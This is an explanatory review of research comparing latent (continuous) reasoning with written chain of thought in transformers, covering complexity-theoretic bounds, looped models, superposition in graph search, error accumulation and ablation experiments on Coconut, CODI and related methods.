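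Written steps achieve less because a short chain of tokens can record very little. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and an input of 64 items, there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible chains of log₂64 = 6 tokens. A circuit can test all 64 in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would produce after the tokens before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it.

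A constant-depth circuit can test every possible chain of log n written steps. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains becomes a higher power of n, which a circuit of polynomial size can still handle. So log n written steps don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, as Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024. For longer chains, Xu and Sato divide the (log n)ᵏ steps into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log n steps each. Using one constant-depth circuit for each block gives a TCᵏ⁻¹ circuit. This method fails for latent steps because a large hidden state can take too many values for a circuit to test them all.

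These results separate the two methods only if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which is conjectured but not proved. Even then, there is a wide gap between the chain lengths they rule out and the length known to be enough. For a problem in TC¹ but not in TC⁰, the theorem rules out written chains whose length grows like log₂n, but not chains that grow like (log₂n)². For a million items, log₂n is about 20 and (log₂n)² is about 400, while the known construction writes about a million tokens.

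### One model for every input length

Xu and Sato's circuit results allow a different model for each input length. This is standard in circuit theory, but developers train one model and use it on inputs of many lengths. Separate models can also be unrealistically powerful, because each one's weights can contain information worked out in advance for inputs of that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, get around this with looped transformers that use one fixed set of weights. They cover two problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. One is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect by reading symbols in order. Tracking shuffled cups is one example. For an input of n symbols, their model runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂n⌉ times and then runs nine more layers, so it runs the block six times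 for 64 symbols.

The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The looped model starts with direct links, and each round doubles the maximum length of the paths it can detect. To find out whether point i can reach point j in at most four links, it looks for a midpoint k that i can reach in at most two links and that can reach j in at most two. A network of 32 points takes five rounds, but each combination of i, k and j needs its own padding (filler) token, for a total of 32³ = 32,768.

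In another paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal extend the result to whole classes of problems. They prove that for each problem in TCᵏ, with k of 1 or more, one looped transformer can solve it using polynomially many padding tokens and about (log n)ᵏ loops. Here TCᵏ includes only problems whose circuits a computer can construct with very little memory, which excludes circuits with answers built into them.

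The proof relies on a problem to which all the others in the class can be reduced. For TCᵏ, that problem is to compute a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input. Merrill and Sabharwal first show that a padded, looped transformer can translate any TCᵏ problem into this form. Further loops then evaluate the circuit.

Looped models need more positions as the problem grows, and they have to process all of them in every loop, but they don't need separate weights for each input length or a larger hidden state. This result doesn't automatically carry over to Coconut, which adds one vector per latent step and leaves the earlier positions unchanged.

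The same mathematics shows that the limits on ordinary transformers matter only for long inputs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity model, seven rounds are enough for 128 points. With those rounds written out as an ordinary network, the model has 17 + 2 × 7 + 1 = 32 layers, a normal depth for a language model. A language model of that depth could therefore, in principle, solve the problem without written steps or loops, although it would need about two million padding tokens. A four-step school problem is far too short for these theorems to rule out an immediate answer.

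### Equal and unequal numbers of steps

Two results about looped transformers and CoT seem to contradict each other, but both can be true because they allow different numbers of steps. Saunshi and colleagues prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that looped transformers can do anything deterministic CoT can, where deterministic means always picking the most probable token. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that looping and padding are less powerful than CoT.

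According to *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues show that a model with T loops can simulate T steps of CoT. The looped model needs blank scratch positions after the question, as *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also points out. During loop t, the model updates only scratch position t, which receives what would have been the t-th written token. A looped model can therefore always fall back on working through a problem one operation at a time. With a strictly sequential chain of 63 operations, it uses about as many loops as CoT uses tokens.

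Merrill and Sabharwal compare a number of loops that grows like a power of log n with a polynomial number of written tokens. With that many tokens, CoT can solve any problem in P. Some problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, seem to have no fast parallel solution. If they have none, that few loops can't solve them, however many padding tokens the model has.

The table lists the problems each method can solve if the model is deterministic. The entries for latent steps assume enough padding or a large enough hidden state.

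| Steps allowed for input length n | Written CoT | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number | Within TC⁰ | Within TC⁰ |
| About log n | Within TC⁰ | TC¹ |
| About (log n)ᵏ | Within TCᵏ⁻¹ | TCᵏ |
| Polynomial in n | P | P |

A model can also combine latent reasoning with written chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer. With L loops per token, the model writes only 1/L as many tokens as the version without loops and needs to look back over only 1/L as many positions. Unlike Xu and Sato's latent model, it has a fixed number of learned parameters, even as the input gets longer and the number of loops increases.

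In this construction, looping moves sequential steps out of the written text without reducing their total number, so it also works for strictly sequential problems. For example, a computation of 64 machine steps could take 64 tokens with one loop each or eight tokens with eight loops each. The number of loops can't be too large relative to the computation's memory use. Zhou and Lu also assume that the input is already in the model's attention cache, arranged by loop, and they don't count the work of putting it there.

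### Where random choices help

Everything so far assumes that the model always picks the most probable token. In practice, language models often draw tokens at random, and Xu and Sato argue that this randomness lets written chains solve some problems that latent steps can't.

The main example is counting the solutions to a problem. If there are three switches, A, B and C, and the condition is "A and B are both on, or B and C are both on", three of the eight possible settings meet it. With 100 switches, there are too many settings to check. Trying random settings doesn't always help either, because the share that meets the condition may be tiny.

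Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a better way to sample in 1983. In the example, each half of the condition allows two settings, so there are four pairs of a half and a setting. The setting with all three switches on appears in two pairs, one for each half. The algorithm draws a pair at random and counts it as a success if its half is the first one that the setting satisfies. This removes the double count, so three of the four pairs are successes. Repeated draws give a success rate close to 3/4, and multiplying that rate by the four pairs gives an estimate close to 3, the number of distinct settings.

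Such an algorithm is called a fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). The user chooses a relative error ε and a failure probability δ. The answer must be within ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and the running time must be polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The deterministic equivalent, an FPTAS, always stays within ε. According to Xu and Sato, nobody knows an FPTAS for conditions like the one about the switches.

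The proof that written chains have an advantage treats each randomly drawn token as a coin toss whose result later steps can use. Franz Nowak and colleagues had already shown that CoT can simulate any randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so it can run any FPRAS. In Xu and Sato's model, latent steps involve no randomness, so an ordinary deterministic computer can reproduce them in polynomial time. If latent steps could approximate every count that has an FPRAS, each of those counts would also have an FPTAS.

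Xu and Sato assume that this is false, at least for problems in which fixing one choice leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For example, setting switch A to "on" leaves a counting problem about switches B and C.

They extend the argument to drawing a solution at random, with every solution equally likely. A model that writes the solution one symbol at a time has to give each symbol the right probability. Two of the three solutions in the example begin with A on, so "A on" needs a probability of 2/3. If A is on, B must be on, and C is equally likely to be on or off. Multiplying the probabilities for "on, on, off" gives 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/3, and inverting 1/3 gives the number of solutions, 3. A latent model that produced accurate probabilities at every symbol would therefore solve the counting problem, which the assumption rules out.

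This assumption is less secure than the ones about circuit classes. Many complexity theorists expect that any problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it. If that holds for approximation problems as well, every FPRAS has a deterministic counterpart and the proven advantage of CoT disappears. Written chains might still be quicker or simpler, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

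The result also depends on the latent method's design. Xu and Sato's latent models can draw their output tokens at random but not their latent vectors, which matches Coconut and CODI. CoLaR draws its latent vectors at random too, so the argument that a deterministic computer could reproduce its steps doesn't apply. A written chain also loses the advantage if the developer always has it pick the most probable token.

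### Tests on small models

Xu and Sato also trained small models, with one or two layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, on four tasks that have fast parallel solutions. In the "word problem", the model has to work out the combined effect of 64 successive shuffles of five objects. The other tasks are deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, evaluating an arithmetic expression in which numbers wrap around after 2, and finding the smallest number of edits that turns one string of characters into another.

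The CoT models learned from the written steps of a standard algorithm for each task, such as combining the shuffles from left to right. Xu and Sato shortened the chains in two ways, either by keeping only evenly spaced steps or by removing tokens in stages with Yuntian Deng and colleagues' method. The table shows the higher of the two accuracies, in per cent.

| Steps | Word problem | Connectivity | Arithmetic | Edit distance |
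|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 CoT steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 CoT steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 CoT steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 CoT steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The word problem shows the difference in step counts most clearly. A model guessing among the 120 possible orders of five objects would score 0.8%. The looped model goes from guessing at four loops to perfect accuracy at six, the depth of a balanced tree with 64 items. CoT makes the same jump between 16 and 32 steps.

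The results don't match the theory exactly. Each loop runs two layers, so six loops amount to 12 layers. Xu and Sato report no score for five loops. The trained model also can't be using the proof's construction, which needs about 15,600 numbers per hidden state. It may instead spread the work over its 64 positions, an alternative that Xu and Sato mention.

The number of written steps needed also depends on the training method. Models trained on evenly spaced steps did no better than chance with 32 steps and needed 64. With the staged method, 32 were enough, so each written step must have handled two shuffles on average. The word problem therefore does not establish a minimum length for a written chain.

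On the other tasks, the looped models again needed fewer steps, but they weren't always more accurate. On connectivity, CoT scored 100% with 64 steps, and the best looped model scored 99.0%. On edit distance, CoT also scored higher, 94.8% to 90.7%, but the looped models were given problems of size 32 and the CoT models problems of size 16.

The sizes differed in the same way on arithmetic, where the looped model reached 99.4% with four loops and CoT reached only 82.5% with 64 steps. But a full written solution to these arithmetic problems or to edit distance grows with the square of the problem's length, so 64 steps are too few to complete it. The table doesn't show how well CoT does on either task with a complete chain.

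Xu and Sato also varied the problem size for connectivity and arithmetic, and the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically. This supports the theory better than any single score, because the theory is about how the number of steps grows. It doesn't show that looping takes less computation, since each loop recomputes every position while a written step processes one new token. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take a similar amount of time on modern hardware.

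The experiments on random choices are less informative. For counting, each CoT model learned to run single trials of Karp and Luby's algorithm, and Xu and Sato combined many trials into an estimate. The looped models were not trained on these trials.

The random sampling task was to colour a network of three points with five colours so that linked points differ. CoT's colourings were spread more evenly over the valid options, while the looped model's were concentrated on a smaller set. A network this small has only 60 to 125 valid colourings, depending on its links, so a deterministic model can easily compute the right probabilities and then sample its output tokens from them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the looped model's failure. Training is a more likely cause, because the CoT model learned from a full record of random recolourings, each marked as accepted or rejected, while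 the looped model was trained only on the final colouring.

### What a model can express and what it can learn

Training may never find the weights that an expressivity proof shows to exist. Xu and Sato, for example, proved theorems about both Coconut and looped transformers but tested only the looped ones because Coconut was harder to train. Even the looped models needed help on three of the four tasks, where training began with short inputs and lengthened them in stages, by two items at a time on the word problem.

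In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal compare the two directly, using ordinary transformers without loops. The task was again to combine shuffles of five objects, using only the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained models with six to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each model, they recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate.

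The number of layers d needed for n shuffles closely followed the line d = 4.8 log₂n − 15.8, so handling twice as many shuffles took about five more layers. The theoretical construction for ordinary transformers uses four per doubling, so training produced solutions nearly as efficient as the one in the proof. On the fitted line, a six-layer model can handle about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Making the network wider helped far less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles, in line with the theory that width is a poor substitute for depth.

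However, these conditions were favourable. The training data gave the correct running result after every shuffle, so the models got feedback on each part of the computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also kept only the best of several training runs for each combination of depth and width. The fitted line therefore shows what training can achieve when it goes well, and an average run may do worse.

Latent reasoning usually gets less feedback during training. Zhou and Lu point out that a model running many loops per token writes down only some of its intermediate states, and that next-token training doesn't directly correct the rest. They conjecture, but have not tested, that such computations may be hard to learn from pretraining alone. This would fit Hao and colleagues' finding that Coconut does no better than the no-CoT baseline without its curriculum, even though the proofs show that continuous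 thoughts can do much more.

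## Why might latent steps help with search and hurt exact calculation?

Researchers have suggested that latent steps may help with search through superposition, where one vector holds many candidate paths at once. Latent steps may hurt exact calculation because they don't commit to a token. Choosing a token discards small errors in the hidden state, while feeding back the whole vector carries them into the next step. Zou and colleagues combine the two mechanisms into a single trade-off, but the arguments for them are separate, and either could be right without the other.

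### Searching a graph with one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies connectivity in graphs with one-way links, an abstract version of ProsQA. Given a starting node and two candidate destinations, the model has to pick the one that can be reached. The paper proves that a transformer with only two layers can always do this if it gets as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart.

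An example graph has the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, E→F and G→H. The start is A, and the candidates are F and H. The longest of the shortest routes is A→C→E→F, so the diameter is 3.

In the proof, the embeddings of different nodes are at right angles to one another, so a sum of embeddings still shows which nodes it contains. Each thought is the sum of all the nodes within reach so far, scaled to keep its length at 1:

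- Start: A
- After one thought: (A + B + C)/√3
- After two thoughts: (A + B + C + D + E)/√5
- After three thoughts: (A + B + C + D + E + F)/√6

To answer, the model compares the last thought with the embeddings of F and H. The match with F is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the match with H is 0, so it answers F. The search is breadth-first, meaning it extends every route one link at a time instead of following one route to its end.

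The first layer copies the two ends of each link to a marker that follows the link in the input. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose source it already contains and adds that link's target. After the first thought, for example, B adds D, and C adds D and E, so D gets more weight than E. Unrelated nodes such as H also get small weights, because attention scores are never exactly zero. A feed-forward network then deletes every node whose weight falls below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal.

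A written chain has to name one node at a time. If it goes from A to B to D, it reaches a dead end and must go back. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best written method that Zhu and colleagues know of takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. An average ProsQA problem has 23 nodes, so that is roughly 500 steps, while the graph's diameter can't exceed 22. But nobody has proved that written CoT needs so many steps.

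The construction also requires the hidden state to grow with the vocabulary so that every node has its own direction, although a trained network could use fewer dimensions if the directions were only nearly at right angles. Each thought extends the search by only one link. On a single line of 32 nodes, the model would need 31 thoughts, while Merrill and Sabharwal's looped model needs five rounds and many padding tokens. A written chain could also name the nodes on that line in 31 steps, so superposition helps only if the graph branches.

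Xu and Sato cite another theoretical paper for the same idea, *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (2025) by Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution by training two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA problems with routes of three or four links. Coconut solved nearly all of them. Written CoT and the no-CoT baseline both scored about 75%, and a written-CoT model with 12 layers reached 83%. The written chains again showed only the correct route, so these scores are limited evidence of how well a model can search in writing.

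In the Coconut model, links from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12 at the first step, while all other links averaged 0.04, as would be expected from breadth-first search. By the fourth step, the average for links from reachable nodes had dropped to 0.29, while links on the correct route scored 2.23. The model seems to search broadly at first, then concentrate on the right answer.

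This focus could have come from training on correct routes, so Zhu and colleagues trained another version whose target at each stage was a random node at the right distance from the start. This version also got nearly everything right, and its thoughts showed a similar pattern.

### How training could produce superposition

Surprisingly, a model trained on one correct route per problem still represents other routes. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simplified version of the two-layer model. The theory tracks μ, a number that measures how strongly the current thought attends to links that start from nodes it already contains. If μ is zero, the model doesn't use the structure of the graph, and if μ is very large, the node with the most incoming links dominates the next thought.

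In the example graph, the correct second step is C→E. E has one incoming link from the nodes reached so far, and D has two. At first, raising μ makes both D and E stand out from nodes that are out of reach, which helps the model predict E. Beyond some point, raising μ makes D stand out much more than E, and the training signal starts to work against further increases.

For this graph, the paper's formula settles at μ ≈ 1.36. D then gets about 2.2 times the probability of E, so the model keeps both as options. At μ = 5, D would get 18 times the probability of E, and E would drop to about 4%. The model would nearly rule out the correct route, through E, because more links lead to D, a dead end.

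This limit on μ exists whenever some reachable node has more incoming links than the correct node. It disappears if training gives the model credit for any reachable node, because the model could then put all the probability on D without increasing its loss. So in this theory, training on a single route preserves the alternatives better than training that accepts all of them.

The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the links correctly, that the earlier thoughts are already perfect superpositions, and that the attention step has no softmax. Zhu and colleagues checked the main prediction on an ordinary two-layer transformer, which reached 96.2% accuracy on ProsQA problems. The gap in attention between links at the edge of the search and all other links grew for about 125 rounds of training and then levelled off. When they gave credit for any reachable node, the gap kept growing.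 The pattern also appeared in the third and fourth thoughts before the model had been trained with more than two, which suggests that it had learned a general rule for expanding the search.

### Do larger models keep several paths open?

Results are less encouraging for Coconut models built from pretrained language models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* converts these models' latent thoughts into token probabilities and finds that the correct entity dominates from the first thought to the last. If the answer is already present in the first thought, the model can't be using the later ones to search for it.

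A vector can contain several options without later layers using them. The Soft Thinking method feeds back an average of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, so its vectors contain alternatives by design. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis by Wu and colleagues, which found that the most probable token still dominates the predictions that follow, so the method behaves much like a model that always picks the top token. It also cites experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on several valid solutions per problem.

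Cui and colleagues tested the breadth-first idea on GSM8K, using Coconut with GPT-2. They avoided ProsQA because their models could solve it with little help from the latent steps. They also had to fix a problem in Coconut: when given fewer latent thoughts than usual, it gave an answer without writing out the remaining steps. Mixing examples from earlier training stages into the later ones fixed this and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%.

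The repaired model did the first few steps of each problem in latent form and wrote the rest. Cui and colleagues sampled the written part 100 times and counted the different final answers. For comparison, a written-CoT model wrote the same number of opening steps without sampling, then sampled the rest in the same way. In the table, Pass@100 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the 100 answers was right, and "majority vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer.

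| | Latent, 1 step | Written, 1 step | Latent, 3 steps | Written, 3 steps | Latent, 5 steps | Written, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different final answers, average | 28.4 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| Pass@100 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 44.1 |
| Majority vote | 44.2 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 39.4 | 43.6 |

When the opening steps were latent, the model could still reach far more answers, and Pass@100 was 20 to 27 points higher than when they were written. With majority voting, the two methods tied after one step, and latent reasoning was about 4 points worse after five. The correct answer was more often among the candidates, but it was no more likely to be the most common one.

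The Pass@100 gap also exaggerates the advantage of latent search. After five fixed written steps, 100 attempts produce only 1.4 different answers on average, so they are little better than one attempt. Fixing the opening steps is a reasonable way to measure how much they leave undecided, but someone using written CoT to explore would sample from the start. The written score rises from 44.1% to 62.2% as the number of fixed steps falls from five to one, and it might rise further with none fixed.

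A model that is uncertain about the solution would also give many different answers, and some would be right by luck. In another test, Cui and colleagues ran all the reasoning in latent steps and sampled only the final answer. CODI with GPT-2 gave an average of 13 different answers per problem, and its Pass@100 was 70.4%, compared with 43.6% for its most probable answer. The test didn't include a no-CoT baseline, which might also have produced many different answers.

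Cui and colleagues conclude that the latent steps prune paths too early for a true breadth-first search, in which the number of options should keep growing. In their test, the average number of different next steps rose from 18.8 after one latent step to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. This rules out the steady accumulation in Zhu and colleagues' construction, at least for this model and task. It is weaker evidence for early pruning, because a school mathematics problem has fewer sensible next steps as it nears its end. The number also fell for written steps, from 3.7 to 1.3.

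They also suggest that closer supervision of the latent steps leaves less room for alternatives. With GPT-2, the closely supervised CoLaR gave 3.2 different answers per problem and Coconut gave 15.8. But SIM-CoT, also closely supervised, gave more answers than the loosely supervised CODI. With Llama-3.2-1B, even CoLaR gave more answers than CODI, 7.6 compared with 6.4.

### Choosing a token and carrying an error

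Zou and colleagues attribute latent reasoning's poor arithmetic to small errors that carry over between steps. Suppose a model has just computed 21/7 and its hidden state points mostly towards "3" and slightly towards "4". If it writes a token, it picks "3", and the next step starts from that token's exact embedding. In latent reasoning, the next step starts from the slightly wrong vector.

To measure how firmly a model commits, Zou and colleagues define the Symbolic Index as the probability of the most likely token at a given step:

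I = max p(u | h, x)

Here u ranges over the valid tokens, h is the hidden state and x is the question. An index of 0.99 means that one token has nearly all the probability, while an index of 0.4 means that the other tokens share 60% of it.

Noise is less likely to change which token the model picks when the index I, the probability of the top token, is high. The model picks the token with the highest score, so an error changes the choice only if it closes the gap between the top two scores. The runner-up has probability at most 1 − I, so the gap is at least log(I/(1 − I)), which is 4.6 for an index of 0.99 and 0.4 for an index of 0.6.

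According to Zou and colleagues, a model with a high index explores poorly because it has settled on one option and gives the others too little probability. They define ideal exploration as giving every valid next step the same probability. Latent reasoning searches well because its index is low, while the high index of written CoT makes it good at calculation.

The other part of the argument concerns how errors build up. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a latent step, the largest factor by which the step can stretch the distance between two hidden states. Each step multiplies the squared error so far by at most L² and adds fresh noise. If the vector has d numbers and the noise in each has variance σ², the fresh noise contributes dσ². After M steps, the expected squared error is

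(1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²) × dσ²

For L = 1, the multiplier is simply M. The table shows how much it depends on L.

| | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| L = 1 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| L = 1.1 | 10 | 27 | 211 |

The multiplier applies to the squared error, so a value of 27 means the hidden state is about five times as far off as it was after one step.

### Weak points in the commitment argument

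Zou and colleagues prove that written chains are immune to what they call sub-decisional noise, which is too small to change the chosen token and so leaves the text the same. The theorem doesn't establish how often real errors are that small, and when an error does turn a "3" into a "4", the next step uses the wrong digit. The result also assumes that the model always picks the most probable token. If the model samples tokens instead, even a small shift in the probabilities will sometimes change the text.

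The error formula is an upper limit. The theorem states it as an equality, but the proof uses "at most" until its final line. The actual error can be smaller because L describes the worst possible stretching, and a step can stretch some differences while shrinking others. In digital electronics, for example, voltages vary continuously, but each logic gate removes small errors by pushing voltages back towards the level for 0 or 1. The gate still has a large L because it reacts very sharply to voltages between the two levels.

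A latent model could correct its errors in a similar way. In Zhu and colleagues' graph search, a threshold does this after every thought by deleting weak traces and resetting the other weights. So feeding back a vector doesn't by itself make errors accumulate, but this example doesn't show whether training would produce such a correction for arithmetic.

Even the upper limit isn't always large. If L is below 1, the multiplier levels off as steps are added, and for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 5.3. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues assume that the latent states settle down or stay within a bounded region, and their plots show successive thoughts moving closer together. If noise doesn't push the states out of that region, the error can't exceed the region's size.

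A low Symbolic Index doesn't necessarily mean a choice is fragile either. The formula gives only a minimum for the gap, and below an index of 0.5 that minimum is negative, so it puts no useful limit on the gap. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each, the gap is log 40, or 3.7, and the choice is quite safe. So the index of 0.2 to 0.5 that Zou and colleagues report for latent reasoning on a GSM8K problem doesn't show that the gap was small.

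The index may also not measure the right thing. During latent reasoning the model never picks a token, so the next step depends on the whole vector and not on how it would translate into words. A thought could store an exact number in a form that barely affects the token probabilities computed by the output matrix. Conversely, a wide spread of probability may only reflect uncertainty about what to do next. In the graph example, a useful thought includes D and E and excludes H, and the index doesn't distinguish such a thought from a vague one.

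The theorems on exploration also have problems. To show that written CoT explores badly, Zou and colleagues assume that its probabilities concentrate on one option, which is close to assuming the conclusion. For latent reasoning, they argue that the probability of the top option stays below some limit, and that this keeps the other options open. But with three or more options, a model can stay within the limit and still practically rule one out. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost zero satisfy a limit of 0.6.

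### Evidence from noise and from training

To test the theory, Zou and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 models. On GSM8K, written CoT kept its accuracy until the noise reached a certain level and then declined sharply, while Coconut began to lose accuracy almost at once. They had predicted this pattern, but they added the noise differently in the two methods. With written CoT, they added it just before the model chose a token, so it could affect later steps only by changing that token. With Coconut, they added it to every thought and fed the noisy thought back into the model.

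The experiment therefore confirms that choosing a token filters out added noise, but it doesn't show how much error builds up in normal use, where errors come from steps the model has learned imperfectly rather than from random noise. These errors may push in the same direction every time, but the formula assumes they are independent.

The evidence is also limited to one small base model, one random seed, 330 GSM8K problems and 300 ProsQA problems, and the Symbolic Index plots show only one problem from each dataset. Noise reduced Coconut's accuracy less on ProsQA than on GSM8K, which Zou and colleagues attribute to a greater tolerance for error in exploratory tasks. A simpler explanation is that Coconut can solve ProsQA almost as well without its latent thoughts.

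More recent work supports the idea that committing to exact values helps with arithmetic. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) introduces VITAL, a model that writes some tokens and keeps the rest of its reasoning latent. In a similar noise test on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL was more robust than Coconut. Numbers make up a much larger share of VITAL's written tokens than of a full written chain. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when they removed intermediate results from CIRF's short outputs.

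A model can also make this commitment without words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes Discrete Latent Reasoning, in which the model chooses from a set of special latent tokens at each step. The paper reports higher accuracy than CODI and ReGuLaR on GSM8K and four other mathematics datasets, and credits the discrete tokens with reducing the build-up of errors. But discrete tokens also allow ordinary next-token training, which is easier than training continuous thoughts, and the easier training may explain the gain.

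Changes in training alone have closed most of the gap that the commitment account was meant to explain. Cui and colleagues changed the mix of training examples and removed about three-quarters of the difference between Coconut and their written-CoT model on GSM8K, even though Coconut still fed its thoughts back without choosing tokens. CODI came even closer to written CoT with GPT-2. Carried-over errors can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, although they may matter more in longer calculations.

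### What the two accounts predict for a new task

A test could use a road network in which every road changes a running number, for example by adding 7 or multiplying by 3, and only the last two digits count. The model has to say which of two depots a driver can reach with the number at 41. A researcher could vary the number of roads leaving each place and the length of the route independently.

If each place has only one road out, there is nothing to search, so the superposition account gives no reason for latent reasoning to do better or worse than written steps. Under the commitment account, written steps should do better, and their lead should grow with the length of the route. If the latent steps learn to correct small errors, the lead should eventually stop growing.

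The superposition account predicts that latent reasoning will do better than a written chain when each place has several roads out, because it could follow all the routes together, with one thought per road, while the chain would have to try them in turn. The advantage should shrink when there are too many combinations of place and running number for the vector to keep apart. With 30 places and 100 possible running numbers, there are 3,000 combinations, but GPT-2's hidden state has 768 dimensions. It could represent more than 768 combinations by using directions that are nearly at right angles, but these would interfere with one another.

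The commitment account gives a less definite prediction for this version, because the task rewards both exploration and exactness and the account doesn't specify which matters more. Zou and colleagues recommend models that switch between the two, so a hybrid that writes down the running number every few steps ought to do well. But each running number belongs to one route. Writing it down would protect that number from error but could make the model drop the other routes, so the hybrid should help most when few routes remain.

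## How can one tell whether the latent steps do the reasoning?

A model can answer correctly after six latent steps without using any of them. In the spoons problem, it might work out the 15 while reading the question and carry it unchanged through all six steps. It might have learned a shortcut that gives the right answer without the intended reasoning, such as picking the category that appears most often in the question. The staged training might also have made the model better at answering directly. We can't distinguish these cases from latent reasoning by accuracy alone.

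Researchers interfere with the latent steps and check whether the answers change. Cui and colleagues did this for Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, using GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B as base models.

### Removing the latent steps

The simplest test is to delete a trained model's latent steps and make it answer at once. If accuracy stays the same, the model doesn't need the steps. If accuracy falls to the no-CoT baseline, the steps produced the model's gain over that baseline. A fall below the baseline means that the deletion also disrupted the model, because it wasn't trained to answer without the steps.

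CODI on Llama scored 55.6% on GSM8K normally and about 30% with no latent steps. The lower score is what one would expect from a model that answers directly, since Shen and colleagues' no-CoT baseline for the same base model was 30.9%. Cui and colleagues instead treat that 30% as a sign of shortcuts. The other 25 points do depend on the latent steps, which makes this one of the better cases for latent reasoning.

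Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT scored almost the same on ProsQA with no latent steps as with the usual number. Only CoLaR did much worse without them. Its accuracy fell to about 50% on ProsQA, the level expected from guessing, and to nearly zero on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is far below the no-CoT baseline, so part of that drop must come from running the model without steps it was trained to use, not just from losing any reasoning those steps did.

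*The Illusion of Superposition?* applies the same test to Coconut on ProsQA, with four pretrained models and several small ones trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Written CoT | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
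| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| From scratch, 2 layers | – | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| From scratch, 4 layers | – | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| From scratch, 8 layers | – | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| From scratch, 12 layers | – | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The pretrained models lost at most one point, while the models trained from scratch lost 42 to 81. The 12-layer model has the same depth and width as GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that something about pretraining or fine-tuning encourages shortcuts.

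But the two groups also learned from different targets. The from-scratch models practised naming the first node on the route after one thought, the second node after two, and so on. With no thoughts, such a model may name a node that is neither of the two possible answers. That would explain scores of 14% and 16% on a question where guessing gives 50%. The drop shows that the model needs its thoughts to produce an answer, but the size of the drop overstates how much of the reasoning happens in those thoughts.

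A model's width also affects how much it relies on its latent thoughts. Among from-scratch models held at about 15 million parameters, one with two wide layers solved 96.0% of problems with its thoughts and 30.9% without them, averaged over three training runs. One with 12 narrow layers fell only from 72.4% to 70.0%, so it made little use of its thoughts. This fits the superposition account, in which a vector needs enough dimensions to keep many nodes apart.

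### Changing the number of steps

If each latent step does part of the reasoning, accuracy should rise as a model gets more steps, up to the number that the problem needs. Cui and colleagues found roughly this pattern on GSM8K. But they trained most of the models with a fixed number of steps and changed it only at test time, so a model might do badly with two steps simply because it was trained with six.

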